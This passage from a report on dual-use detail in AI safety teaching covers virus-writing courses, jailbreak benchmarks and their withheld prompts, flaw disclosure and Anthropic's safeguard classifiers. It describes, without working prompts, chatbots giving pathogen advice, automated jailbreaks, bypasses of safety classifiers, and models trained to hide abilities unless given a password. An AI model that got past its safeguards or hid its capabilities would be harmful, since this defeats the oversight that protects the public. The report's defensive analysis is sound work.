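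None of these results comes from a before-and-after test of skill. They are consistent with the courses working well, but also with capable, motivated people enjoying a few weeks together and feeling more confident afterwards.

### Virus writing at the University of Calgary

In May 2003 the University of Calgary announced that undergraduates would learn to write computer viruses. The teacher, John Aycock, believed that people who want to stop viruses should be able to write one, according to *School without thought* (2003), a reply to the announcement in the trade publication Virus Bulletin. The anti-virus industry was appalled, the word a consultant at the security company Sophos used in Times Higher Education's *PC virus course is 'likely to backfire'* (2003). The university refused to drop the course.

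eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy* reported that two groups of anti-virus professionals criticized the course in a joint statement and proposed substitutes for writing viruses. They said students could take apart existing viruses, which were plentiful, and could write safe programs that showed how an infection gets in but could not copy themselves. One supporter of the course replied that real virus writers already had all the tools they needed, and that most people who take formal classes don't intend to do harm.

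The course went ahead in the autumn under rules borrowed partly from biology laboratories. In *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*, Aycock and Barker (2004) grouped the safeguards as legal, ethical, social, behavioural and technical. Students signed a contract drawn up by the university's lawyers and spent the first fifth of the course on law and ethics before they could enter the laboratory.

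The laboratory was a brick-walled room with two cameras and no outside network connection. People entered one at a time with their own card keys. Nobody could carry a phone, disk or other electronic device past a strip of bright tape on the floor, and Aycock made a show of leaving his own phone behind. Students worked in pairs, and a computer would not start a session until both had typed their passwords, so no student could misuse it alone. Every piece of malicious software had to contain something that stopped it running outside the laboratory or after December 2003. When the term ended, technicians wiped the disks.

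Aycock and Barker reported only minor maintenance problems, none involving security. Outside reviewers also improved the rules by objecting to the original plan, which let students bring disks in as long as they didn't take them out again. But there was no plan for containing a virus that escaped, only for investigating afterwards, and nobody had measured whether the contracts and ethics lectures changed anyone's behaviour.

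Two years later Aycock started a course on spam and spyware. According to *Teaching Spam and Spyware at the University of C@1g4ry*, it took at most 16 students and required good grades. Undergraduates also wrote an essay on why they wanted to take it, and graduate students had an interview. Only enrolled students could attend lectures, and Aycock checked their identity. Assignments came in pairs. Students first wrote spyware to steal a password for an imaginary bank, then exchanged programs and wrote software to detect and remove one another's spyware.

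Security companies were friendlier to the spam and spyware course than to the earlier virus course. One chief executive said he would rather hire an engineer who already knew how spam worked, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*. The companies may have been friendlier partly because a spam program doesn't spread by itself. Aycock rated the new laboratory medium-security and the virus laboratory high-security.

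Aycock had two main arguments for the course. The first was that it supplied good information about the whole subject, including defences, which was much harder to find than attack tools. A would-be spammer could find bulk-mailing software with a search engine in four minutes, and had no need to spend four years at university first. The second was that students learn better by doing. One of the sources Aycock cites for this is a 1990 article about hands-on activities in technology education, so it can't show that writing spyware teaches defence better than taking spyware apart.

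An open alignment course can't copy most of the Calgary rules, because it has no laboratory, contract or card key. It can still use the imaginary bank and pair attack with defence. Its exercises can also use code that runs only against a practice model supplied with the lesson, much as the Calgary viruses ran only in their laboratory.

### Does teaching attacks work?

For his doctoral thesis, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (2009), Martin Mink tested whether students who learn attacks understand security better. Mink had taught attack methods since 2003 and thought the results were very good. He compared two introductory courses on the same subjects, one concentrating on attacks and the other on protection. Students took tests of knowledge and security awareness, and a practical final test that counted the security flaws they found. The attack group tended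 to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Mink concluded that the study needed to be repeated with more data.

*Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) is based on the same research, but its abstract mentions the tendency in favour of attack teaching without saying that it was not significant. A teacher who read only the abstract could easily think the question was closer to settled than it is.

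The best evidence that students misuse such lessons comes from the United Arab Emirates. *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* (Trabelsi, 2011) describes exercises in blocking and intercepting traffic on a local network. The students' overall performance improved, but each time they practised in the isolated laboratory, attack traffic from their laptops on the university's own network rose considerably. The isolation contained the attacks made in the laboratory, but the students could still use what they had learned elsewhere. Aycock and Barker had already acknowledged that no laboratory technology could stop a person who chose to work outside it.

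The traffic shows that some students used what they had learned where they shouldn't have. It doesn't show how many did or whether they caused any damage, and some may have been practising or showing off. Their teacher knew them and the university could watch the network they used, but an open course has no equivalent way to notice such misuse.

Other teachers also report both benefits and risks. The abstract of *Teaching DNS Spoofing Attack Using a Hands-on Cybersecurity Approach* reports "enhanced student performance" along with significant ethical issues. *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills* draws on student surveys and logs of malicious activity. It warns of a potentially high risk of illegal use but still strongly recommends teaching attacks, combined with ethics. That recommendation is reasonable if the gains are large, but the only direct comparison between the two kinds of course did not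 find a clear gain.

An instructor at the US Military Academy made a more modest claim in *Why You Should Start with the Offense* (2019) that attack and defence courses teach the same core concepts, and that attack is the better way to teach them. If so, the choice of target matters little for learning, and a deliberately vulnerable program would be enough.

### A class on pandemic agents

Sometimes a class produces information more sensitive than anything the teacher provided. In a 2023 MIT course, students without science training spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) reported in *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* that the chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and gave advice about obtaining and making them.

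The abstract lists the kinds of help the students received but does not name the pathogens or suppliers. It is therefore at about level 2, although the students had level 5 material on their screens. The paper also recommends precautions, including independent tests of models before release and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt, the critic of the horsepox coverage, was a co-author. The chatbot paper also drew attention to a danger, but Esvelt and his co-authors did so to warn a specific audience.

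The exercise can't show how much the chatbots helped, because no comparison group tried the same task with a search engine. It surely taught the students that a safeguard can fail, but they could have learned that from a harmless topic that the chatbots were also meant to refuse. The hazardous subject made the result newsworthy to policymakers, which benefited the research more than the teaching. A class that repeated the exercise today would take on the risk without telling policymakers anything new.

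Similarly, one of the projects that McDougall and O'Rourke found most impressive at ARENA that year was an automated jailbreak that worked on three language models. The bootcamp's syllabus for that round didn't cover jailbreaks. Good students with general skills and free time at the end of a course can produce level 4 material by themselves.

### What a harmless task can teach

Learners can use the Wikipedia game to discover a mistake that could also spoil a dangerous-capability evaluation. A programmer, yarv, rebuilt the game as a separate project, *wikigame-agent*, and fixed a fault in which Wikipedia was limiting the agent's requests and the software returned confusing errors. An evaluator who missed a fault like that would blame the model for failures caused by its tools.

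A stand-in task can teach some things better than the real one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the user's message contained a password, then tested how much of the ability they could recover without the password. They knew the models' full ability, so they could measure exactly how much each attempt had missed, which someone testing a new model for a dangerous ability cannot do.

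Red teaming has harmless versions too. In Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, players try to get a chatbot to reveal a secret password. In the workshop Weedon and colleagues ran, a participant falsely told the history tutor chatbot that Sigmund Freud was afraid of spiders, and it kept repeating the claim. Students can work out how often this real failure happens, and under what conditions, without any risk.

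| Skill | Harmless exercise | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the best from an agent | The Wikipedia game | Models that refuse to help |
| Finding a hidden ability | A model trained to hide its skill at arithmetic | Whether other models would hide an ability in the same way |
| Testing a safeguard | A practice chatbot with a secret to keep | How current commercial safeguards behave |
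| Writing and scoring a test | Questions about a subject the student knows well | Recognising when a question is itself hazardous |
| Judging whether biological advice would work | Advice on an ordinary, safe laboratory procedure | Specialist knowledge of the dangerous case |

Stand-ins help least with the task in the last row. General skill in evaluation isn't enough to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is correct. That usually takes years of biology, which an alignment course can't provide however much detail it includes. The published studies have not tested how well skill from any of these exercises transfers to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Exercises that transfer better would also be more useful to someone with bad intentions.

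### Where the gain levels off

For most learners, the benefit of more detail probably levels off after level 3. Learners who know that safeguards fail, and roughly why, can read a company's safety report with some suspicion. Those who learn a general testing procedure can also run their own tests. Ready-made code at level 4 also helps beginners, who can study a complete working example and find where their own attempt went wrong, but it helps just as much when the code's task is to play a Wikipedia game. Level 5 material is useful mainly to the few people who will write or mark tests in that subject.

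Student comments also support this. Some of ARENA's latest participants wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose a baseline and tell a real difference from chance, all of which is level 3. Tan and colleagues found that students who asked for "more technical" teaching often wanted only a short demonstration. The team now plans instructor-run demonstrations of five to eight minutes, which let students watch a safeguard fail without taking home the file that broke it.

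This is indirect evidence, because students may not know what would have taught them most. A better test would copy Mink's design, teaching the same lesson to one group at level 3 and another at level 4, then asking both to evaluate an unfamiliar model with a known hidden ability. Both versions could use harmless tasks, but the test would need more students than Mink had.

Teachers also have a practical reason to prefer level 3. ARENA warns that AI safety techniques can become obsolete within months, but a student who has learned to set a baseline and count failures can apply those skills to later models.

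## What do AI evaluators publish, and what do they hold back?

AI evaluators also have to decide how much detail to release, and several have published explanations of their decisions. Many stop at about level 3. Some of their reasons for holding back the rest don't apply to a course.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds standard tests for AI, released the first complete version of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers sent each model 264 plainly worded harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories such as violent crime, privacy and "indiscriminate weapons", and also sent versions of every request altered with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses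 was 11.08 per cent for the plain requests and 18.65 per cent for the altered ones.

The models varied widely around this average. The three smaller models got worse by about 21 percentage points on average, which implies that the five larger ones hardly changed. Three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't yet say why. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the automated judge may have misclassified the answers.

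MLCommons split almost every part of the benchmark into something it published and something it kept:

| Part | Published | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | A classification of jailbreaks by mechanism, and the method of choosing among them | Which attacks the team used, with their settings and code |
| Prompts | The public set of about 12,000 requests from which the 264 came | The altered prompts, and which attack went with which request |
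| Scoring | The rubric, the rules for calling a response unsafe, and the judge's error rates | The models that do the judging, their instructions and their thresholds |
| Results for each model | An overall grade and the change under attack | Breakdowns by type of harm or type of attack |
| Results for each type of harm or attack | Averages across the models | The individual prompts, responses and scores |

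Everything in the published column is at levels 1 to 3. The altered prompts and the code are at level 4, and some of the stored responses may be at level 5, because the models sometimes answered requests about weapons.

### Why MLCommons held things back

Maple and colleagues treated each decision as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow rather than the typical harm. For each category, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the content had any lawful use, and how capable the likely attackers were. They also asked whether attackers mainly lack information or materials.

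A course author could usefully ask that last question too. If people who want to do harm already know how but can't get the materials, a lesson gives them little help. Maple and colleagues judged that a lack of specialised knowledge holds back attackers who want indiscriminate weapons, and that the worst outcomes would be catastrophic. For these weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models.

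The worst-case rule is harder to apply to lessons on safeguards, because an author can imagine a terrible worst case for almost any of them. Much therefore depends on the word "realistically". The rule also leaves out benefits, but MLCommons did not apply it that strictly, even to child sexual exploitation, the one category whose content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons now expects to publish them in a later version.

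MLCommons withheld the breakdowns for each model in all eleven categories this time because they would have been unreliable. One of its member organisations had suggested publishing results this sensitive only with margins of error, and MLCommons agreed. Each model received just 24 plain requests in each category, so a single response changes its rate by more than four percentage points. The judge also gives only a yes or a no, with no measure of its uncertainty. A reader who saw only the gap in the results might assume that MLCommons withheld the numbers because they were dangerous.

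Another reason for withholding these details was to stop developers from tailoring their models to the test. If they knew the prompts, they could train a model to refuse those and leave it just as weak against others. If they knew how the judge worked, they could tune the model's answers to score well.

MLCommons took all of its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined reader could find them. But the team tested each attack's documented settings on three models and kept the settings that succeeded most often. That selection would save an attacker a lot of trial and error, which makes it a good example of Bostrom's attention hazard. A course that published a list of the jailbreaks that currently work best would create the same hazard, even if the list contained only links.

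MLCommons now names the models it tests, though it kept them anonymous in version 0.5, released in 2025. Naming a weak model helps attackers choose a target, but it also warns businesses that might build on it. Developers got 14 days' notice before publication, which can't have done much to protect copies already in circulation.

### What outsiders can check

Withholding the prompts makes the results harder to verify, but the published error rates let readers find a problem. Maple and colleagues compared the automated judge with human labels on 859 responses. The judge labelled 16.4 per cent of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9 per cent of the safe ones as unsafe. A judge with those error rates would report at least 37.9 per cent of responses as unsafe, even if all of them were safe. The benchmark's headline figures, 11.08 and 18.65 per cent, are both below that minimum.

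So the judge must have raised far fewer false alarms in the main run than in the check, perhaps because the check contained more confusing responses. Outsiders can't tell how many fewer, so they can't correct the headline figures. Maple and colleagues do warn that the rates are not precise estimates.

Somebody with access to the stored responses could resolve this. MLCommons keeps them for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, but so far it has reported only one review, in which a member organisation looked at the attack code. A review by somebody outside the consortium would be more convincing.

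Readers could see other weaknesses from the written description, without seeing any prompts. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses in the check, and a single reviewer labelled the rest. One of the eight models had also helped write the prompts for one of the attacks, which may have made that model look weaker than it is. Maple and colleagues reported this and calculated that leaving out the attack would not change the model's grade. Students could learn a good deal about evaluation from these admissions, which are all at level 3.

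### The case for open tests

In 2024, Patrick Chao and colleagues released JailbreakBench, a benchmark whose harmful requests, working jailbreak prompts and judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, are all public. Researchers who submit a new attack must also submit their prompts. Chao and colleagues consider this openness necessary for reproducibility. Earlier teams had often withheld their prompts and measured success in different ways, which made their results hard to repeat or compare.

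MLCommons's experience supports that complaint. Its team could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers, partly because the models were newer and partly because researchers define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others count only an answer that gives the attacker what they asked for.

Maple and colleagues reply that developers can train against open prompts and tune their models to an open judge, which raises scores without improving safety. They cite research that found most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately. Some evaluators compromise between publishing and withholding. MLCommons' general safety test has one set of prompts for public practice and keeps another for official results. SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, controls access to its data and issues new versions. Another group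 regenerates its prompts so that old ones lose their value.

Which approach is better depends on who will use the results. Researchers comparing defences need identical prompts, while a company choosing between products needs a test that the sellers haven't seen. A class is much more like the researchers, because students learn more when they can run the same items and argue about the scores, and nobody will choose a product based on those scores. A course therefore has little reason to worry about developers gaming its exercises, and the remaining reason to withhold anything is misuse. If the target is a practice chatbot guarding a made-up password, a teacher can follow JailbreakBench's example and publish everything.

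### How to report a test without giving away the questions

Tests of biological and chemical knowledge are more difficult to publish because the questions themselves may be hazardous. In August 2025 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what AI companies should report about such tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and other organisations. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

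| Group | Examples of what a report must state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Who might misuse the model, how, and which scores would suggest that it has or lacks the ability |
| Test construction | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how grading worked |
| Elicitation | The model version, the safeguards that were active, and how testers drew out its best performance |
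| Model performance | Average or best scores, the uncertainty, and the number of runs |
| Comparison | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no human score |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, and any notable disagreement |

A reader can give each criterion a full point, half a point or nothing. The criterion about scores may teach students the most. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a company giving its model a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates average 60 per cent. The company decides beforehand that a lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, because answering the questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill and would call for more tests. This reasoning is entirely at level 3 and would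 be the same for a test on a harmless subject.

Every report must also include at least one sample question and answer, and must say whether it is typical. If the sample is hazardous, the company may black out most of it, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. The example in the standard removes the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps, but gives the number of missing steps, their approximate word count and the question's difficulty, which is at the 54th percentile. This lets readers judge what kind of test it was while learning almost nothing about biology.

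Companies may redact some details, such as exactly how testers got past a safeguard. They don't lose marks for this if they show the details to an independent party, for example a government AI safety institute, and the report says so and includes a statement from that party. This gives readers more assurance than a company's promise that its methods were sound, but they still have to trust an institute that may depend on the company's cooperation for its next test.

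McCaslin and colleagues say they grade how well an evaluation is reported, not how good it is, so a company could get full marks for describing a poor evaluation thoroughly. The first version covers only question-and-answer benchmarks, so it isn't enough for red teaming or for uplift trials like those with novices.

The standard would work well in a course, because students can apply it to real documents without seeing anything hazardous. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard's criteria. A class could grade a newer report the same way and then debate where to give half points.

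### WMDP

The questions in an older benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), are public. A group of academics and consultants released it in 2024 with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is called a proxy because the questions test knowledge related to weapons without asking for the most dangerous facts. The group also filtered out sensitive material before release. The benchmark's format puts it at level 5 because it includes an answer key, but its content should be much milder than that level suggests.

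The filtering also limits what anyone can infer from a score. A model that does badly probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too, but one that does well may have learned only safer, related facts. Because the test is public, anyone can run it and look for mistakes in the key, but developers can also train on the questions. McCaslin and colleagues quote a researcher who found that models' scores on the biology part had levelled off well below 100 per cent, which suggests that the test no longer distinguishes between good models and that some of its answers are wrong.

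In a course, WMDP is most useful as an example of a design decision, the use of a proxy test. Students can discuss what such a test leaves out, then write one for a harmless skill and see how well it predicts performance on the real task.

### Is elicitation itself sensitive?

Methods for eliciting dangerous capabilities may be sensitive to publish, though less obviously so than question banks and jailbreaks. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. In *Singapore Consensus*, which came out of that meeting, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write that rival companies and countries may benefit from telling one another about dangerous capabilities they discover, but that methods for eliciting more of these capabilities from a system, "rather than just testing them, could be sensitive to share".

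The warning is one sentence long and comes just after a call for research on more reliable ways to elicit harmful capabilities. Its distinction is also hard to apply, because proper testing already requires elicitation, and Song and colleagues don't say which methods they mean.

STREAM asks companies to list their elicitation methods, the tools they gave the model, and the limits on time and computing. Full marks require a detailed description of each. If showing that the elicitation was thorough would mean revealing a sensitive detail, an independent party can vouch for its thoroughness instead. STREAM thus evidently treats most elicitation technique as publishable, even for biological tests. A course that teaches general technique on a Wikipedia game has even less reason for concern. The warning would matter more for a lesson that recorded which adjustments had most improved a model's answers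 about pathogens, because that would combine the method with the hazardous subject.

### A working managed-access scheme

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) examines how well companies that make DNA to order can screen for proteins designed with AI. The paper is public, but the researchers arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, to hold the sensitive data and software.

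Researchers who want the material apply to IBBIS with their name, their institution and a description of what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the application. IBBIS has sorted the files into tiers by hazard, from fairly harmless summaries up to working software, so an applicant can be cleared for some files without being cleared for all of them. Before receiving any files, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

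IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer run the scheme. Microsoft, where several of the authors work, gave IBBIS an endowment so that the scheme would not depend on finding a new grant every few years.

This plan answers most of the questions the US government couldn't resolve when it tried to restrict the bird flu papers in 2012. It had the advantage of being settled before publication, with a journal that agreed to it. The remaining difficulty is that recipients may leak what they receive, and the penalties in an agreement can't undo a leak.

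A managed-access scheme also gives a few people control over who can check a result. The committee can judge biosecurity experience, but a sceptic from another field might find it harder to show a legitimate need. IBBIS could ease this concern by publishing how many people apply, how long they wait and how many it turns down.

Few courses could run anything like it. An instructor would need a review committee, legal agreements, secure storage and enough money to maintain the arrangement after the course ended. A teacher who does get access to such files has promised not to share them, and so can't use them in even a small class.

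### When somebody finds a new flaw

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with a jailbreak that nobody else knows about. The usual practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has passed such reports to software companies and helped them agree on a publication date.

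Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run reward programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but accept only approved researchers, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement can cover a flaw even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity is more open, because anyone can report one without signing an agreement and can publish after settling the timing with the company.

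Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful request and received only an automated reply. Google says such programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks, which need long-term work by people from several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They are campaigning for a change and draw partly on their own frustrating experiences, but the companies' published rules support much of what they say.

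They want non-disclosure agreements to cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but to let researchers describe a flaw in general terms once it is fixed. That would put the public description at about level 2. They also want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and tell every affected company. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had already called for such an organisation, along with protection for researchers who act responsibly, and *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposed standard reports and rules for testers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes how reports might be routed. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to all reports about a particular version of its Llama model.

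*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026. FLARE-AI is a free website where anyone can fill in a form about a flaw and send it to several organisations at once. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can go to the CERT Coordination Center, whose staff can review them and contact the companies concerned. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

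A useful report can contain little detail. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), the form's core required fields are the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. The form also has a place for evidence. A developer will usually want the exact prompt, but organisations that only need to know about the problem can manage without it.

This matters to courses because their students find new flaws, as with the automated jailbreak from an ARENA project. A student who signs a non-disclosure agreement to report a flaw may be unable to present the project in class, and should know that before signing. The student may also have broken the developer's terms of use by testing the model. Neither problem arises with a practice model that the course supplies. Coordinated disclosure achieves less for an open-weight model, because copies already downloaded stay unfixed.

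### What a course can cite, link to or host

The practices differ in how much they make public, and a course can use all of them in some form:

| Practice | Highest public level | What a course can do |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons benchmark | 3 | Link to the report and teach from its rubric and error rates |
| JailbreakBench | 4 | Cite the paper and discuss its rules, but leave the prompts out of the lesson |
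| STREAM | 3, with redacted samples from level 5 | Host a copy of the checklist, if the licence allows, and have students grade reports |
| WMDP | 5 in form, after filtering | Cite it and have students write harmless questions of their own |
| Protein-design data at IBBIS | About 3 in the paper | Link to the paper and tell qualified researchers where to apply |
| Reports of new flaws | 1 or 2 before a repair | Link to the reporting form, and wait for a repair before discussing details |

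Linking is usually better than hosting when someone else controls the material, because a link leads to the current version and keeps any access check in place. A copy on the course site would bypass the check if IBBIS moved the file to a stricter tier, and would keep a wrong answer after a benchmark's owners corrected it. Linking directly to a file of working prompts loses this advantage, because readers can get level 4 material with one click, much as if the course had hosted it. Linking to the paper that describes the prompts is a reasonable compromise.

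A teacher using redacted samples can ask students what they can tell about a question's difficulty from the visible part, or whether the company hid more than it had to. But asking them to work out the missing words, with or without a chatbot, would undo the redaction.

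## Is there any point in leaving out what is public or what an AI can supply?

A course author who cites a paper but leaves out its working prompts may doubt that this achieves anything, since readers can often find the prompts with a search engine. Chatbots have made the doubt more serious. Unlike a search engine, which returns scattered pages of uneven quality, a capable model can explain a method, correct a reader's mistakes and fill in whatever the author left out.

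### What "already public" means

The objection is right about a good deal of material. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, based on what they add to the tools attackers already have. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw back then, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same discovery would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A lesson about Log4Shell likewise gives an attacker almost nothing that a free tool doesn't already provide.

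Yet on the same scale, a jailbreak gets the highest score for "discoverability" if it is already public. Publicity makes a method less dangerous if attackers can already get what it produces, but more dangerous if the results are still hard to get any other way. A jailbreak that still gets expert hacking help out of a powerful model is not safe to teach just because it is well known. People who defend a lesson by saying that its contents are public should therefore explain whether they mean the method or the results.

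Lewis and colleagues start from a similar rule, that information is highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. They add that the risk of publishing an easily discovered fact depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are few and sophisticated, they probably know the fact already or will soon work it out, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. Publishing it can be risky when there are a large number of unskilled attackers, because many of them would never have worked it out. Open courses for beginners explain things to people who can't easily work them out alone, so the fact that an expert could find a detail in an afternoon is a weak reason to include it.

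### Collecting, correcting and ranking

Lewis and colleagues also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece is less hazardous when many others are missing, and the piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous. Suppose that a project requires five facts, all of them somewhere online. An unskilled person has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of four facts and a 20 per cent chance of finding the fifth. If these chances are independent, the person finds all five about 13 per cent of the time:

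0.9⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.13

A page that supplies one of the easy facts raises the chance of having all five to about 15 per cent, and a page that supplies the hard one raises it to 66 per cent. A page with all five raises it to 100 per cent, although it contains nothing new. Having the facts is still far from carrying out the project, as the laboratory trial with novices showed.

A fact can also be public but hard to tell apart from incorrect versions of it. Anthropic's scale gives a jailbreak a lower score if the jailbroken model produces many answers and only some of them work, because an attacker needs expertise to tell which. A teacher who has tried everything and kept only what works has already done that sorting for the attacker. MLCommons's selection of public jailbreaks was sensitive for the same reason.

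A course's reputation can also help an attacker decide which instructions to trust. If the same prompt appears in an anonymous forum post and in a lesson by a named instructor, the reader has much better reason to believe that the lesson's version works and is up to date. Good teachers earn this trust by checking their material, so a more careful course would give an attacker more reliable instructions.

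For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched a public collection of web text for documents about dual-use biology so that they could train AI models without them. They released the models but withheld the removed documents "in an abundance of caution". Anyone could already download the text those documents came from, so the researchers mainly withheld the work of picking them out.

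None of this shows how much a typical lesson adds. Much of what a course collects is general machine learning, and organizing it helps everyone a little, including the occasional person with bad intentions. The argument is strongest when the collected facts all serve one harmful purpose.

### Gaps that give something away

Leaving something out can also show an attacker where to look. Lewis and colleagues describe two cases in which public concern about a weapon made other people want it. Japan took the Geneva ban on biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and began its own programme. Al-Qaeda started its programme after noticing American concern about bioterrorism. Those warnings were general, whereas a lesson containing the note "we have removed the third step because it is too dangerous" shows readers exactly which step to look up.

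Timing also matters, because restricting information late can draw attention to it, as happened with the bird flu papers. Lewis and colleagues add that attackers learn from the public argument which approaches experts fear most, and that the publicity can reward people who want notoriety. If a course deleted a page after complaints on social media, the archived copy would probably attract more readers than the original page had.

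A general rule reveals much less. If a course announces at the start that none of its exercises will run against a live system, readers learn nothing about which attacks work best. Lewis and colleagues also suggest not drawing attention to a misuse that experts could infer from a discovery. They concede that this has drawbacks and may stop working as scientific writing becomes easier to understand. Chatbots have surely sped up that change.

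*Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* similarly advises people who find a weakness in the checks on DNA orders to take as few steps as possible towards an actual hazard, because demonstrating the weakness may spread more dangerous knowledge than describing it. A teacher can likewise tell students that a safeguard failed, and roughly why, without demonstrating the failure.

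An attacker may learn from an omission that the missing step matters, but would gain more from the step itself. The risk of signalling is therefore a poor reason to include such details, though it is a reason to leave them out quietly and preferably early.

### How far model safeguards protect an omission

Whether a chatbot will fill the gap depends partly on its developer. In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and organisations that maintain critical software, because it was so good at hacking. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. The classifiers act in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.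 Vetted users can get Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these safeguards removed.

An author who leaves a dangerous step out of a lesson is partly relying on these classifiers, because the reader may ask Fable for it. The classifiers did well in tests before the launch. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to win a reward for a universal jailbreak, which would remove the safeguards almost entirely, and none succeeded. Another outside tester found that Fable refused every single-message request for help with a cyberattack, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A lesson that reprinted old jailbreaks would therefore have given an attacker very little help with Fable. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all such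 jailbreaks.

Problems with the safeguards emerged within three days. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify some software flaws, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that officials feared hostile groups could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often.

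Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because much weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but comparing Fable with other available models was the right test, and a course author can use it too. If a free model readily gives a correct explanation, leaving it out of a lesson achieves little.

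Developers also have protections that authors lack. Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days to investigate misuse and, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), to catch jailbreaks that get past its other defences. Nobody can monitor what readers do with a web page in the same way. A developer can also take account of who is asking. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the same question may be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, so a filter based only on wording will refuse some researchers and help some attackers. He proposes checking institutional affiliation before a model answers questions about subjects such as advanced virology. If such schemes work, leaving out hazardous biology will deprive few people who need it, because they can get it through the developer.

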